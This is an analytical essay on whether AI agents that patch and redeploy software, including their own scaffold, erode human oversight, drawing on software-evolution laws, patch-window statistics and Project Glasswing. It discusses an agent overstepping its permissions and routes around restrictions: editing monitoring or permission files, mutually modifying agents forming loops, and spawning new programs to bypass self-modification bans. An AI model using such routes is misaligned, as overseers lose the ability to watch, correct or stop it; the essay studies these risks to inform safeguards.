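# Why a capable AI might need to patch and redeploy software itself, and what that means for human oversight

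## The claim and the terms it uses

Software maintenance is the work of keeping a program useful after its release. It includes fixing bugs, closing security holes, adapting the program when the systems around it change, and installing each new version on the machines that run it. For most of the history of computing, people did this work themselves, with some help from scripts. AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions without a person dictating each step, and they now do a growing part of this work.

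One argument in AI safety starts from the routine work of patching and redeploying software. An AI that did a great deal of useful work on its own would have to keep software running, perhaps including its own, and could not wait for a person to approve every change. But the programs people use to monitor, correct and shut down an AI are also software, so an AI that can repair and reinstall software may be able to alter those programs, by accident or on purpose.

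In a hypothetical example, a chain of pharmacies puts an AI agent in charge of its ordering service, which collects orders from the shops, checks what insurers will pay for, and sends purchases to wholesalers. Three problems arise within a month. First, the service's security certificate expires. This small file proves the identity of the chain's server, and the wholesalers' computers reject connections without a valid one. Second, someone publishes a flaw in a library, a package of ready-made code by outside authors that the service uses to read incoming files. Third, an insurer changes its interface, the format in which its computers accept requests, and requests in the old format are rejected. By the end of the month, the service is unsafe and partly unusable, even though its code hasn't changed.

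### The life of a change

A patch is a change to existing software that repairs a fault or a security flaw. In the library example, the patch installs the new version of the library and rewrites a few lines of the ordering service that relied on the old version's behavior. The new version becomes available after a researcher reports the flaw and the library's authors publish a fix with a notice. The patch window is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given machine, and attackers can read the notice during that time.

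Next, the chain tests the change by running a separate copy of the changed service on made-up orders and checking the results. Testing catches only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, so in review a second person reads the change and looks for the rest. Approval is that person's decision to let this particular change go ahead, before it takes effect. Merging adds the change to the shared main copy of the code, from which later versions are built. Programmers usually do all this in a pull request, a page that holds the proposed change, the test results and the reviewers' comments.

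Merged code has no effect on the pharmacies until it is deployed, or put into live use. Redeploying means replacing the running version with the changed one. A careful operator starts with a few pharmacies and watches the error counts and the volume of orders. If the numbers look wrong, the operator can do a rollback, which returns the live system to an earlier version. In this case, a rollback also brings back the security hole, and it cannot recall a wrong order that has already reached a wholesaler.

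Engineers automate much of this sequence with a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment) pipeline. A single change can then have many authors. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) traces a change that starts as a human request, is generated by a model, passes through an editing assistant and automated tests, is approved in a pull request and is deployed automatically. The approver may also be an AI, and Dykstra points out that its approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. From here on, "approval" means approval by a person.

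### The parts of an AI system

Most parts of the pharmacy's agent are ordinary software. The exception is the weights, the numbers that make up the AI model. Training sets these numbers, and a programmer cannot correct a wrong one the way they would correct a wrong line of code. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a coding agent's scaffold as a loop in which the model takes in the state of the task, reasons about it and acts, with direct access to a terminal, files and compilers. Monitoring software records what the agent does and raises alerts. All of this runs on machines and through accounts whose keys determine the agent's write access, meaning which software and data it may change. The operators install changes to the AI system, such as new weights or new instructions, through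 an update channel.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, made a similar list for a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own code. It includes the agent, the developer who sets its tasks, the tests and reviews before deployment, the monitoring, the computing infrastructure, and the policies and permissions. The policies and permissions set the agent's instructions, the limits of its sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code), the review requirements and the alert thresholds, so changing them affects every other operation at once. Much of this exists as code and settings, and a program with write access to those files could edit them the same way it edits an ordering service.

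An AI system can also change substantially while its weights stay fixed. Examples in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) include a failed tool call that leads to a more robust connector, a user's correction that becomes a stored preference, and a dangerous action that becomes a permission rule. If the AI makes these changes itself, all three count as self-modification, which means an AI changing its own weights, scaffold or other running code. The permission rule is especially important because a system that can write such a rule can presumably delete it.

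### Whose software, and how much authority

An AI might maintain other people's software, the tools its own work depends on, or its own code. The first is the familiar case, and examples include a chain's ordering service or a library that someone else wrote. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI agents to find and patch flaws in vendors' products without waiting for the vendor. At a software company, the tools an agent depends on include complex build systems, internal tooling and CI/CD pipelines, according to *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026). If these tools break, the agent still runs but cannot finish its job.

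Patching is delicate when the code is the agent's own. *VIGIL* (2025) observes that agents at the time could not act on evidence of their failures until a person edited their prompts or code. It proposes a second program used only to monitor, maintain and improve the working agent.

These three are easy to define separately, but they can overlap, as the faulty library shows. The same package may be used in the ordering service, the deployment pipeline, the agent's scaffold and the monitoring software. If it is, an instruction to remove the flaw wherever it occurs requires the agent to edit its own scaffold and the software that monitors it.

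How much authority the AI has is a separate matter, with four degrees:

1. It proposes changes, and people decide whether to merge them.
2. It merges changes, and people decide when the result goes live.
3. It deploys changes, so that live systems change with no human decision in between.
4. It maintains a system indefinitely: it finds the faults, chooses what to change, deploys, watches and rolls back, for months or years.

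Repairnator, a research prototype, is at the first degree. It watches for failed builds, writes patches and opens pull requests for people to judge. It is one of the examples in *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026), whose main distinction is between making a repair and changing the rules under which repairs go out. Writing a patch or rerunning a test is a local repair, while editing the deployment policy, the approval gates or the rollback threshold changes the rules. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan looked at a selection of prototypes and commercial platforms, which they don't claim was systematic, and found none that lets an agent change the rules without human approval.

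They worry that an agent's permissions will gradually expand. An agent allowed to write patches later gets permission to edit workflow definitions, then deployment thresholds, and each extension looks reasonable when somebody grants it. This expansion would be hard to avoid at the fourth degree, because the pipeline is also software and will need repair.

Indefinite maintenance is still far short of self-sufficiency, which means that AI systems can keep themselves running and growing with no human labour. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra imagines AI systems that, together with factories, mines, chip plants and robots, could maintain themselves if every human died. But the pharmacy's agent would stop at the first long power cut. The argument about oversight applies as much to systems like the pharmacy's agent as to the ones Cotra imagines.

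### What oversight means

Oversight, in its basic sense, is people's ability to see what an AI does, correct it and stop it. Carlucci and colleagues call its absence loss of control, which they define as the state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. The time condition matters a great deal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident disclosed by OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, but the run did not end until 2.5 hours later. Whether anyone was in control during those 2.5 hours depends on what the agent could do in that time.

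The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) observes that a regulation can guarantee the possibility of intervention, but not that the person in charge can still tell whether intervention is warranted. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes that systems have clear bounds at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards. Neither assumption holds for an agent that rewrites its connectors every week.

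Approval is one instrument of oversight among several. A company might stop approving individual changes and still maintain oversight through good logs, a working rollback and a working off switch. It might also lose oversight while keeping approval, if a person clicks "approve" on changes that nobody understands. Much of the disagreement over the argument below is about how much oversight remains without approval.

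### The argument in four premises

1. Software in use stops doing its job unless someone keeps changing it.
2. For some useful work, people cannot write, approve or install the changes fast enough or in sufficient number.
3. An AI doing that work must therefore change and redeploy software without a person's approval of each change.
4. An AI with that power can alter the software through which people watch, correct and stop it, or it becomes too costly to stop.

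The conclusion is that the ability which makes the AI useful also weakens oversight, unless people keep the two apart.

The pharmacy example illustrates premise 1, a pattern that the computer scientist Meir Lehman formulated as "laws" of software from the 1970s on. It doesn't support premise 2, that people are too slow, because one competent engineer could approve all three changes a month. Support for that premise has to come from harder cases, such as thousands of services that need changes at once, or a flaw that attackers exploit within hours of its announcement.

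Being unable to wait for people is also different from preferring not to. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that sessions of its model Claude are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. They connect this with Amdahl's law, which says that the steps left at their old speed limit how much faster the whole process can get. If the figure is taken at face value, an infinitely fast model would finish a session only 1.25 times as fast, because the waits would remain, while removing the waits would make the session five times as fast. That is a strong reason to drop approval, but it does not show that the work is impossible with approval, and the "must" in premise 3 holds only where the work would otherwise fail.

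Premise 3 also covers some harmless arrangements. For example, the chain could decide once that certificates renew automatically and leave the renewals to a fixed script with no AI in it. No person approves each renewal, but people chose the category and know what the script can affect. An agent with general permission to fix whatever breaks does not have these limits.

Premise 4 contains two dangers, alteration and dependence. The first is that an AI may alter the software used to monitor it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that AI developers use models internally to write code and to train, evaluate and monitor other models, often with access to sensitive systems. At such a company, the software that AI maintains may overlap with the software that monitors AI. Even a corrigible AI, one disposed to accept correction and shutdown, can break the logging code with a bad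 patch. The second danger is that people may come to depend on the AI. Suppose the pharmacy chain has let its engineers go. Switching the agent off would do little harm that day, but it would do a great deal when the next certificate expired and no engineers were there to renew it.

Keeping the two apart would mean at least denying the agent write access to the monitoring, the permissions and the off switch. But these are also software in use, so premise 1 applies to them, and someone other than the agent would have to maintain them. People may be able to do this if the protected part stays small.

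No well-known work seems to state all four premises together. The argument draws on debates among software engineers about maintenance and pipelines, among security researchers about delegated authority, and among AI safety researchers about loss of control. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, come closest to stating all four. In their account, AI companies first hand the work of AI research to AI systems, then its review, then the decisions, because each step people still do becomes a bottleneck. Oversight weakens as AI reviewers filter what people see and the volume of work overwhelms them. They add that people still made the consequential go/no-go decisions as of November 2026.

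Their subject is research, however, and competition is the main force in their account, whereas premise 1 starts from the decay of software. A rule that binds all the competitors might bring back the human approver if competition was the reason for removing them, but it would leave the software broken if the reason was that repairs cannot wait.

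## Why software needs continual repair, and when people are too slow

Meir Lehman worked in IBM's research division and based his laws of software evolution on how IBM's programmers kept changing large programs. He had three laws in 1974, five by 1980 and eight by 1996. Premise 1 is close to the first, the law of continuing change. Rickard's *Laws of Software Evolution* quotes the 1980 version, in which a program in use "undergoes continual change or becomes progressively less useful", until people judge it cheaper to replace the program than to keep changing it.

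Lehman meant this only of some programs. *Laws of Program Evolution*, a set of University of Washington teaching slides, separates P-type programs, which have a precise definition, from E-type programs, which have to fit a changing environment. A program that sorts a list of numbers is P-type. The meaning of "ascending order" won't change, so a correct sorting routine from 1975 is still correct. The pharmacy chain's ordering service is E-type, because it has to work with insurers and wholesalers and comply with the law. It also changes its own environment. Once shops can order every hour, they keep less stock, and then they want the service to run at night too.

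By 1996 Lehman had limited his first law to E-type programs, as quoted in djplaner's *Laws of Software Evolution*. His second law says that a program grows more complex as people change it, unless somebody works to keep it simple. If so, each repair tends to make the next one harder.

Neamtiu, Xie and Chen tested all eight laws on nine open-source projects, with 705 official releases and a combined 108 years of history. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every project. For each of the other six laws, either some projects broke it or the data were inconclusive. This is decent support for the law of continuing change, but the researchers chose projects with long release histories, so they were unlikely to include a program that people had stopped changing. Their result therefore shows that live projects keep changing, but not what happens to a program that everyone leaves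 alone.

The mechanism is better evidence for that than the statistics. The pharmacy's unchanged code failed once because a date passed and once because an insurer changed its format. The library's code was just as faulty the day before somebody published the flaw, and only people's knowledge of it changed. Such flaws can go unnoticed for a long time. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes one that Anthropic found while examining 25 open-source projects. One setting made clients prove their identity with a certificate. Another was only supposed to delay that check, but it switched the check off. The program had accepted both settings together, without a warning, for 21 years.

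### Software that runs for years untouched

Some software doesn't need continual repair. The controller of an old lift may run for twenty years without a patch because it has no network connection and its motor and buttons never change. Formally verified software is another example, because its developers prove mathematically that the code meets its specification, which rules out entire classes of bugs.

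These cases refute premise 1 as a statement about all software, and they also show what exempts a program. A proof covers the specification and some assumptions about the hardware, but it cannot keep the specification up to date. Even if the pharmacy's ordering service had been verified, it would still produce perfect requests in a format that the insurer no longer accepts. Isolation lasts only as long as people maintain it. Refrigeration controllers sound about as self-contained as lift controllers. But *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that attackers disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October 2026. According to Danfoss, which made the systems and is the source for the report, most were older models that no longer received patches.

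So premise 1 should be restricted to software that attackers can reach or that deals with things that change. That covers most of the software a business would want an AI to run, but it might not cover an off switch. If engineers can keep the switch small, isolated and precisely specified, it may need so little maintenance that there would be little temptation to hand it to the AI.

### Three meanings of "need"

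Premise 2 claims that people are sometimes too slow or too few. When they are, whether an AI needs to act without approval depends on what would go wrong if it waited.

- **Impossible otherwise.** No number of people could do the work while approving each change.
- **Too slow to be safe.** People could do the work, but the harm would arrive before the approved fix.
- **Too slow to compete.** The approved fix would arrive in time, but a rival that skips approval would work faster or more cheaply.

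The differences matter because they determine what would remove the need. If waiting is unsafe, keeping attackers out during the wait would help as much as a faster fix. If waiting is merely uncompetitive, a rule that binds all the rivals would be enough. Only work that is impossible with approval forces a choice between dropping the approval and giving up the work.

### A review queue

Suppose the pharmacy chain has grown, and its agent now proposes 40 changes a day. A reviewer needs 30 minutes for each change and has 6 hours a day for reviewing, so one reviewer can review 12. Three reviewers can review 36, and the queue grows by 4 changes a day. After 20 working days, 80 changes are waiting, and a new one waits more than two days. A fourth reviewer would raise capacity to 48 a day and clear the backlog in ten working days.

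If the agent gets faster and proposes 400 changes a day, the chain needs 34 reviewers, each checking about 12 changes a day. The chain could hire that many, but the salaries would be a large expense that a rival without reviewers would avoid, so the need to skip human review comes from competition. If the chain keeps its three reviewers, each change gets 2.7 minutes of attention, though the chain could still tell a regulator that a human had looked at every change.

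A long queue doesn't have to delay an urgent patch, because a reviewer can take that patch first and finish reviewing it in half an hour. Office hours are a bigger problem, since a patch that is ready on Friday evening waits until Monday unless somebody is on call. With somebody on call, approval makes the chain unsafe only if attackers are fast enough that half an hour is too long, or if urgent patches arrive faster than the people on call can review them.

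### The patch window

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, measures the time from the release of a patch to the first observed attack using the flaw. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) compiles figures from Mandiant and Google. The time fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22, 5 days in 2023 and −1 day in 2024, and the estimate for 2025 is −7 days. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before there was a patch.

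Defenders are much slower. ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which put the median time to fix flaws already known to be under attack at 43 days. The share of organisations that fully patched such flaws fell from 38% to 26%. The same article gives an average time from disclosure to attack of 53 days in 2024 and about 8 hours in 2026. The 2024 figure almost certainly measures something different from Mandiant's −1, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than any one number.

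Hurrying can still help when the average is negative. ProjectDiscovery's *the vulnerability curve bent with the ai curve* uses Mandiant's data for 2023, in which attackers had used about 70% of the exploited flaws before a patch existed, to argue that most exploitation hits bugs nobody could have patched in time. But this is true only of the first victim of each flaw. In late August 2026, attackers were using two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, before anyone had made them public. Researchers with AI tools built working attacks within a day of the disclosure, and four days after it a single campaign hit hundreds of organisations. A quick response would have mattered a great deal to those organisations, provided that a fix was available.

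Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, has the most direct evidence on the patch window. Google's analysts reported the first attackers they had seen automate the whole process of turning a published fix into an attack, with no person directing it. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) notes that Google had not observed any fully autonomous attack of this kind in the wild as of the previous edition, two months earlier.

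Attackers have always been able to use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. But turning the flaw into an attack took skilled labour, and attackers with limited time would presumably focus on the most valuable targets. When software does this work, even an obscure program on a small company's server becomes worth attacking, and the delay before an attack may shrink to hours. In May, India's cyber-security agency asked organisations to fix actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible, according to the Hindustan Times.

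Claims about how far this has gone call for caution. Google found the software on one exposed server, which also held data stolen from victims, but the press accounts give no count of successful break-ins. Information Age reports that many AI-written attacks don't work. Google also sells an AI defence service and promotes it in its announcement of the findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

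The company's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, concludes from the report that defenders must adopt AI agents "instead of relying on manual effort to keep up", according to the Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. He argues that the defence has to be autonomous because the attack is. This doesn't follow for attacks on flaws with published fixes, because people have already written the patch and it only needs to be installed. A prewritten script can do that at three in the morning without any AI.

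### Project Glasswing

Someone still has to write the patch, and the best-known evidence on this comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports 23,019 possible flaws in those projects, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were also high or critical.

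By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average. Anthropic said the limit was human capacity, since people have to confirm each flaw, report it, and design and install the fix. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. But the update gives two other reasons for the low count. Maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it.

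Anthropic was also part of the bottleneck, with another 827 confirmed flaws waiting for it to report them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Alan Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's statement that independent human triage, the sorting of real and serious reports from the rest, "is the rate limiting step". Six security firms were doing most of that work, and Anthropic could have hired more.

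By contrast, the same update reports that customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to the customers fixing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually goes through a disclosure process and then waits for a volunteer. Mozilla, which employs engineers to work on Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview.

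These numbers don't compare neatly with the 75, since Anthropic doesn't give the severity of the 2,100 or say how many flaws the customers left unpatched. The customers seem to have been fast because they had paid staff with authority over their own code. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool that generates proposed fixes, which leaves the decision with the customer, and nothing in the update suggests that customers had stopped approving changes.

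By November the totals looked much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public ledger, with 217 marked as fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gives a breakdown, but some of its percentages are wrong. It puts the fixed share below 0.5% when the counts give 0.57%, and it calls 4,866 "almost 13%" of 5,276, which is 92%. (13% is the share of all 37,966.) Recomputed from the counts, the shares depend heavily on what goes in the denominator:

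| Date and group of flaws | Total | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, serious, reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14.2% |
| May, all severities, reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% |
| November, all severities, reported to maintainers | 5,083 | 217 | 4.3% |
| November, all findings | 37,966 | 217 | 0.57% |

The last row is the most striking but the least informative, because most of those findings had never reached the volunteers who maintain the software. The third row is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping, although some of those reports may have been only weeks old.

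Some fixes also seem to be missing from the ledger. VulnCheck, which keeps its own list, attributed 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws (CVEs) to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes on the ledger. A catalogue entry doesn't prove that a patch exists, but maintainers usually publish the two together. Even if all 442 flaws have been fixed, they make up 1.2% of the findings.

### What the critics dispute

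VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in this subject too. Its analyst Patrick Garrity accepts that AI is good at finding flaws but doubts that the ones Anthropic found are very dangerous. Attackers had used only two of the 442. More than 1,650 findings were duplicates, and Anthropic withdrew another 419. Garrity had warned in September that the longer findings go unaddressed, the more of them other people will find and fix first.

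The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) was blunter in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He found it weird that maintainers had patched almost nothing, called the data "fishy", and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at this work. A commenter reasonably pointed out that Schneier couldn't know this without the missing data.

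The most useful critic is probably Daniel Stenberg, because he has to deal with the reports. He founded curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic had rated 44 of them low in severity and one medium, and that many came with a suggested patch. By VulnCheck's count, the curl team had decided on 25 of them at the time of publication, and had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities.

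Stenberg is not dismissing AI reports in general, however. A month earlier, in *ignore the slop* (2026), he called them "typically accurate and correct", if too wordy, and insisted that a responsible project can't ignore them. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation goes further, saying in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that Anthropic's reports are as good as people's and sometimes better. The article also reports that professional testers checked 97 findings of high or critical severity. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known, and one was invalid.

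The two records are compatible. The 97 findings were ones the scanner rated serious, and they were spread over 48 projects. Curl's were mostly minor, and people have been auditing curl heavily for years. Whether a minor oddity counts as a vulnerability depends on what the project promises its users, and the scanner can get that wrong. A clean scan doesn't prove that code has no flaws, either. In August, Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools reported no further flaws in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) then announced six confirmed flaws found by a rival tool from Fort's own company.

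For premise 2, the criticism is a good argument against panic and an even better one for keeping human reviewers. If few of the findings are dangerous, a slow response does less harm, and speed matters less than one might infer from the figure of 37,966. But discovering that a finding is worthless also takes human judgement. An agent that patched everything on curl's list without asking would have made at least 19 changes for no security reason, each with some chance of breaking a program that billions of devices use.

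### Other ways to keep up

More maintainers would help, as the fourth reviewer helped the pharmacy, and funding can pay for some of them. Anthropic has agreed to support Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, in helping maintainers sort their reports. But new hires add little in their first months because learning somebody else's code takes time. AI can do part of the patch writing and leave the decision to people. Systems from AIxCC, a US government contest, have already written working patches.

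Safer programming languages prevent a large family of bugs in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, but programmers using any language can still make mistakes like the two settings that cancelled each other out. The 25 projects where Anthropic found the configuration problems included some in Java and Python, which already protect against most memory errors. Rewriting a large old program in a safer language also creates a huge set of changes that someone has to review.

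Hardening, which means closing off code and connections that outsiders don't need to reach, is more promising because it can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Anthropic found that OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, let strangers reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before checking whether the server's settings allowed that code. The developers responded with a version that, according to TechRadar, put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in. One such change keeps outsiders away from all the bugs in the closed-off code, including any that attackers find before a patch is ready.

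Automatic installation shortens the delay between a published fix and a protected machine. Phones and browsers already use it. The maker's engineers write and approve the patch, and the owner decides once to let updates install automatically. The danger is that a single bad update can reach everyone at once, as happened in July 2024, when an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Automatic installation also can't help machines like the French refrigeration controllers, for which nobody writes patches any more. Where it can be used, it removes most of the 43 days without giving an AI any discretion.

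### Which work is too urgent for approval

None of this evidence shows work that would be impossible if people had to approve it. The Glasswing backlog comes closest, but it has a more ordinary explanation, which is that a few security firms and many volunteers received more reports than they could handle.

Waiting to install published fixes is often unsafe on machines that attackers can reach. The gap between 43 days and a day or less is so wide that doubts about the individual figures hardly affect this conclusion. Operators have good reason to stop approving these installations one machine at a time. To replace that approval, they need only an automatic updater with staged releases and a working rollback, not an AI that decides what to change.

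The case is weaker for writing the fixes. Two weeks is a long time if attackers can find the same flaw with a similar model, but there is little sign so far that they are finding the flaws Anthropic found. Approval also takes up only a small part of the two weeks. If an AI wrote the patch in ten minutes and a maintainer spent half an hour approving it, the project would get nearly all of the speed gain.

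That leaves one case in which an AI might have to both write and deploy a change without asking. Attackers are exploiting a flaw, no vendor has a patch, the software is used by only one organisation or is too old for support, and nobody competent is on call. Thousands of organisations could be in that position on the same night. Each could take the vulnerable service offline until morning, which is safe for a shop's loyalty scheme but much less so for a pharmacy's prescriptions or a hospital's records. Nobody seems to have measured how often this situation arises.

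Most of the other changes an agent would make, like the pharmacy's 400 a day, are not emergencies. A company that skips approval for them does so to save money and time.

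## Whether an AI must be able to change its own code

So far the pharmacy chain's agent has worked on the chain's software. But the agent's own scaffold also needs maintenance, and it may contain the same faulty library. Under premise 3, the agent would maintain the scaffold itself, without waiting for a person's approval.

The case for an AI patching its own code is weaker than the case for it patching other people's software. If a bad setting stops the scaffold from starting, the agent isn't running, so the repair has to come from outside. If the agent is still running, it can usually report the fault instead of fixing it. Faults that make the agent wrong without stopping it are harder to handle, because the broken part may be the one that would have detected the problem. VIGIL's separate maintenance program is one way to handle such faults, and it doesn't require giving the agent write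 access to its own code.

People can also keep up more easily when every copy of an agent runs the same code. If a company sells an agent to 10,000 businesses, one engineer can approve a fix for all of them, and an automatic updater can install it overnight. This stops working once the agents start to change themselves, because their changes create much of the maintenance that then seems to make self-modification necessary. Suppose each agent rewrites one connector a week to suit its own customer. The company now has 10,000 different changes a week to review. At half an hour each, with 30 hours of reviewing per person per week, it would need 167 reviewers.

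### Repair and improvement

Repair brings a program back to a standard that people have already set for it, and improvement raises the standard. Either can involve the scaffold or the weights:

| | Repair | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Replace the faulty library | Add a tool that searches past orders |
| Weights | Retrain the model to stop it misreading one insurer's codes | Retrain the model to be more capable in general |

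The weights need little upkeep because a file of numbers doesn't decay. The information in them can become outdated, but a change to the scaffold can often compensate. If an insurer introduces new codes, for example, an engineer can add them to the model's instructions. Retraining is a much bigger step because it can change a vast quantity of numbers at once, and reviewers have to judge the result by testing the new model's behaviour. It also needs data and a lot of hardware, which people can withhold.

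A rule that lets an agent repair itself but not improve itself would be convenient but hard to apply, because many changes could count as either. For example, if an editing tool can only overwrite whole files, letting it replace a single passage could be a repair, because the tool worked badly, or an improvement, because it did work. Somebody would have to classify each change before it went live, so the agent would still need approval for each one.

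### An AI that only reports its bugs

People who worried about AI risk were already arguing online in the early 2010s about whether an AI must be able to change its own code. Sceptics pointed out that a careless change could break the AI and that a malicious AI could remove its own safety features. An AI that couldn't change its own code could report a bug and wait for a person to fix it. If it had too many bugs for people to fix by hand, it probably wouldn't run well enough to fix them all without adding more.

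Suppose a program has N bugs and each repair introduces r new ones on average. Fixing the original bugs takes N repairs, fixing the bugs those repairs introduce takes rN more, and so on. The total is N/(1 − r) if r is below 1; otherwise the work never ends. With 100 bugs, a careful agent with r = 0.5 needs 200 repairs, while a careless one with r = 0.9 needs 1,000. If a reviewer catches half of the careless agent's new bugs, r falls to 0.45 and the total to 182, so the work could finish sooner even if the reviewer is slow.

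But a buggy AI could still be good at repairs. Its bugs may be in the scaffold, while its programming skill is mostly in the weights, so a capable model with a buggy scaffold could have a low r.

One of the other side's three replies was that a capable AI could get around the restriction by writing an entirely new program, running it and turning itself off. The sceptics compared the AI to a web page, which can perform any calculation but can't replace the browser unless somebody lets it start programs on the computer. That seems right, so the restriction has to cover which programs the AI may run as well as which files it may edit. A coding agent with a terminal can already start new programs. But web pages also persuade people to install software, so permissions alone aren't a complete safeguard.

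The second reply was that learning is a form of writing code. An AI that learns as people do has to store new methods and use them later, and a stored method is a small program. The sceptics hoped to filter these methods the way a proof checker accepts only valid steps, but methods that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. Browser makers have been patching their sandboxes for decades because of the same problem. A filter would work better for a narrow kind of method, such as a rule for reading an insurer's codes, than for anything a programmer might write.

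The last reply was that self-improving rivals would overtake the restricted AI, and its safety would then be worth little. If this is right, waiting is too slow to compete, but that is no reason to think the restricted AI would fail at its work. The reply also applies far more to improvement than to repair, since a rival gains little by replacing its own faulty library a few hours before everyone else's updater does.

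### The calculator problem

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that doesn't extensively modify itself. Arbital was a website of reference articles, many of them on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. In this design, the first AI powerful enough to change the world's situation runs on algorithms that people already understand. Its advantage might come from a very large computing cluster. People monitor its processes and the problems it works on.

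According to Arbital, several hard problems would become much simpler if an AI did not redesign how it thinks. One is reflective stability, which roughly means that an AI keeps the same goals and safeguards when it rewrites itself. Another is ontology identification, or finding where the AI's internal picture of the world represents the things people care about. A method for reading an AI's thoughts may stop working after a redesign, whereas people would need to solve the problem only once for a fixed design.

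An AI designed not to improve itself forgoes whatever capability self-improvement would have added, and nobody knows how much that is. Arbital gives this as one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, did not restrict itself to such designs.

Arbital also concedes that intending to build a non-self-improving AI doesn't guarantee getting one. People can't edit their brains, so they built calculators to do arithmetic better than their brains allow. An AI that would do better by thinking differently could likewise build an outside program to do some of its thinking. An inspector who compared the AI's own code with last month's would find no change. To prevent this, people would have to watch what the AI builds, and they might still miss some cases.

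The benefits also depend on whether people can understand how the algorithm works. With current models, engineers know the training procedure in detail but can interpret only a little of what the weights represent. Freezing such a model still helps because earlier test results continue to apply, but it doesn't provide the transparency that Arbital described.

A commenter on the article doubted that self-modification differs meaningfully from AI systems designing AI systems. The commenter argued that if people can control this year's AI, using it to help design next year's won't make the new one much harder to control, and that if they can't control this year's, they have already lost. The reply was that AI may be good at designing AI without being any help with control. It cited Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved itself somewhat, although Lenat had to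 handle all the problems of control himself.

The most important factor is probably what people can test. A benchmark can show that a new design is better at programming, but a human may have to judge whether it does what people want. If so, automated development will tend to advance capability faster than control, whether an AI edits its own code or another AI's. The commenter who raised this possibility thought there was a good chance of working around it.

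### When A improves B and B improves A

Suppose two agents, A and B, each have write access to the other's scaffold but not to their own. A improves B, and the improved B then improves A. The pair has modified itself even though neither agent changed its own scaffold, so a rule against self-modification would not prevent this if it applied to each program separately.

A better test is to draw an arrow from one program to another whenever the first can change the second without a person's approval. If the arrows form a loop, the system can modify itself. VIGIL's maintenance program has an arrow to the working agent, but there is no loop unless an arrow also leads back.

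In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell distinguished agents from tools such as Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the driver. A tool version of the pharmacy's agent would display a patch for the library and the reasons for it, then stop. Tool versions of A and B would each suggest changes to the other, and people would install the ones they liked, so neither system would change the other itself. Repeated rounds of improvement would still be possible, but their speed and safety would be limited by how quickly and how well people judged the suggestions.

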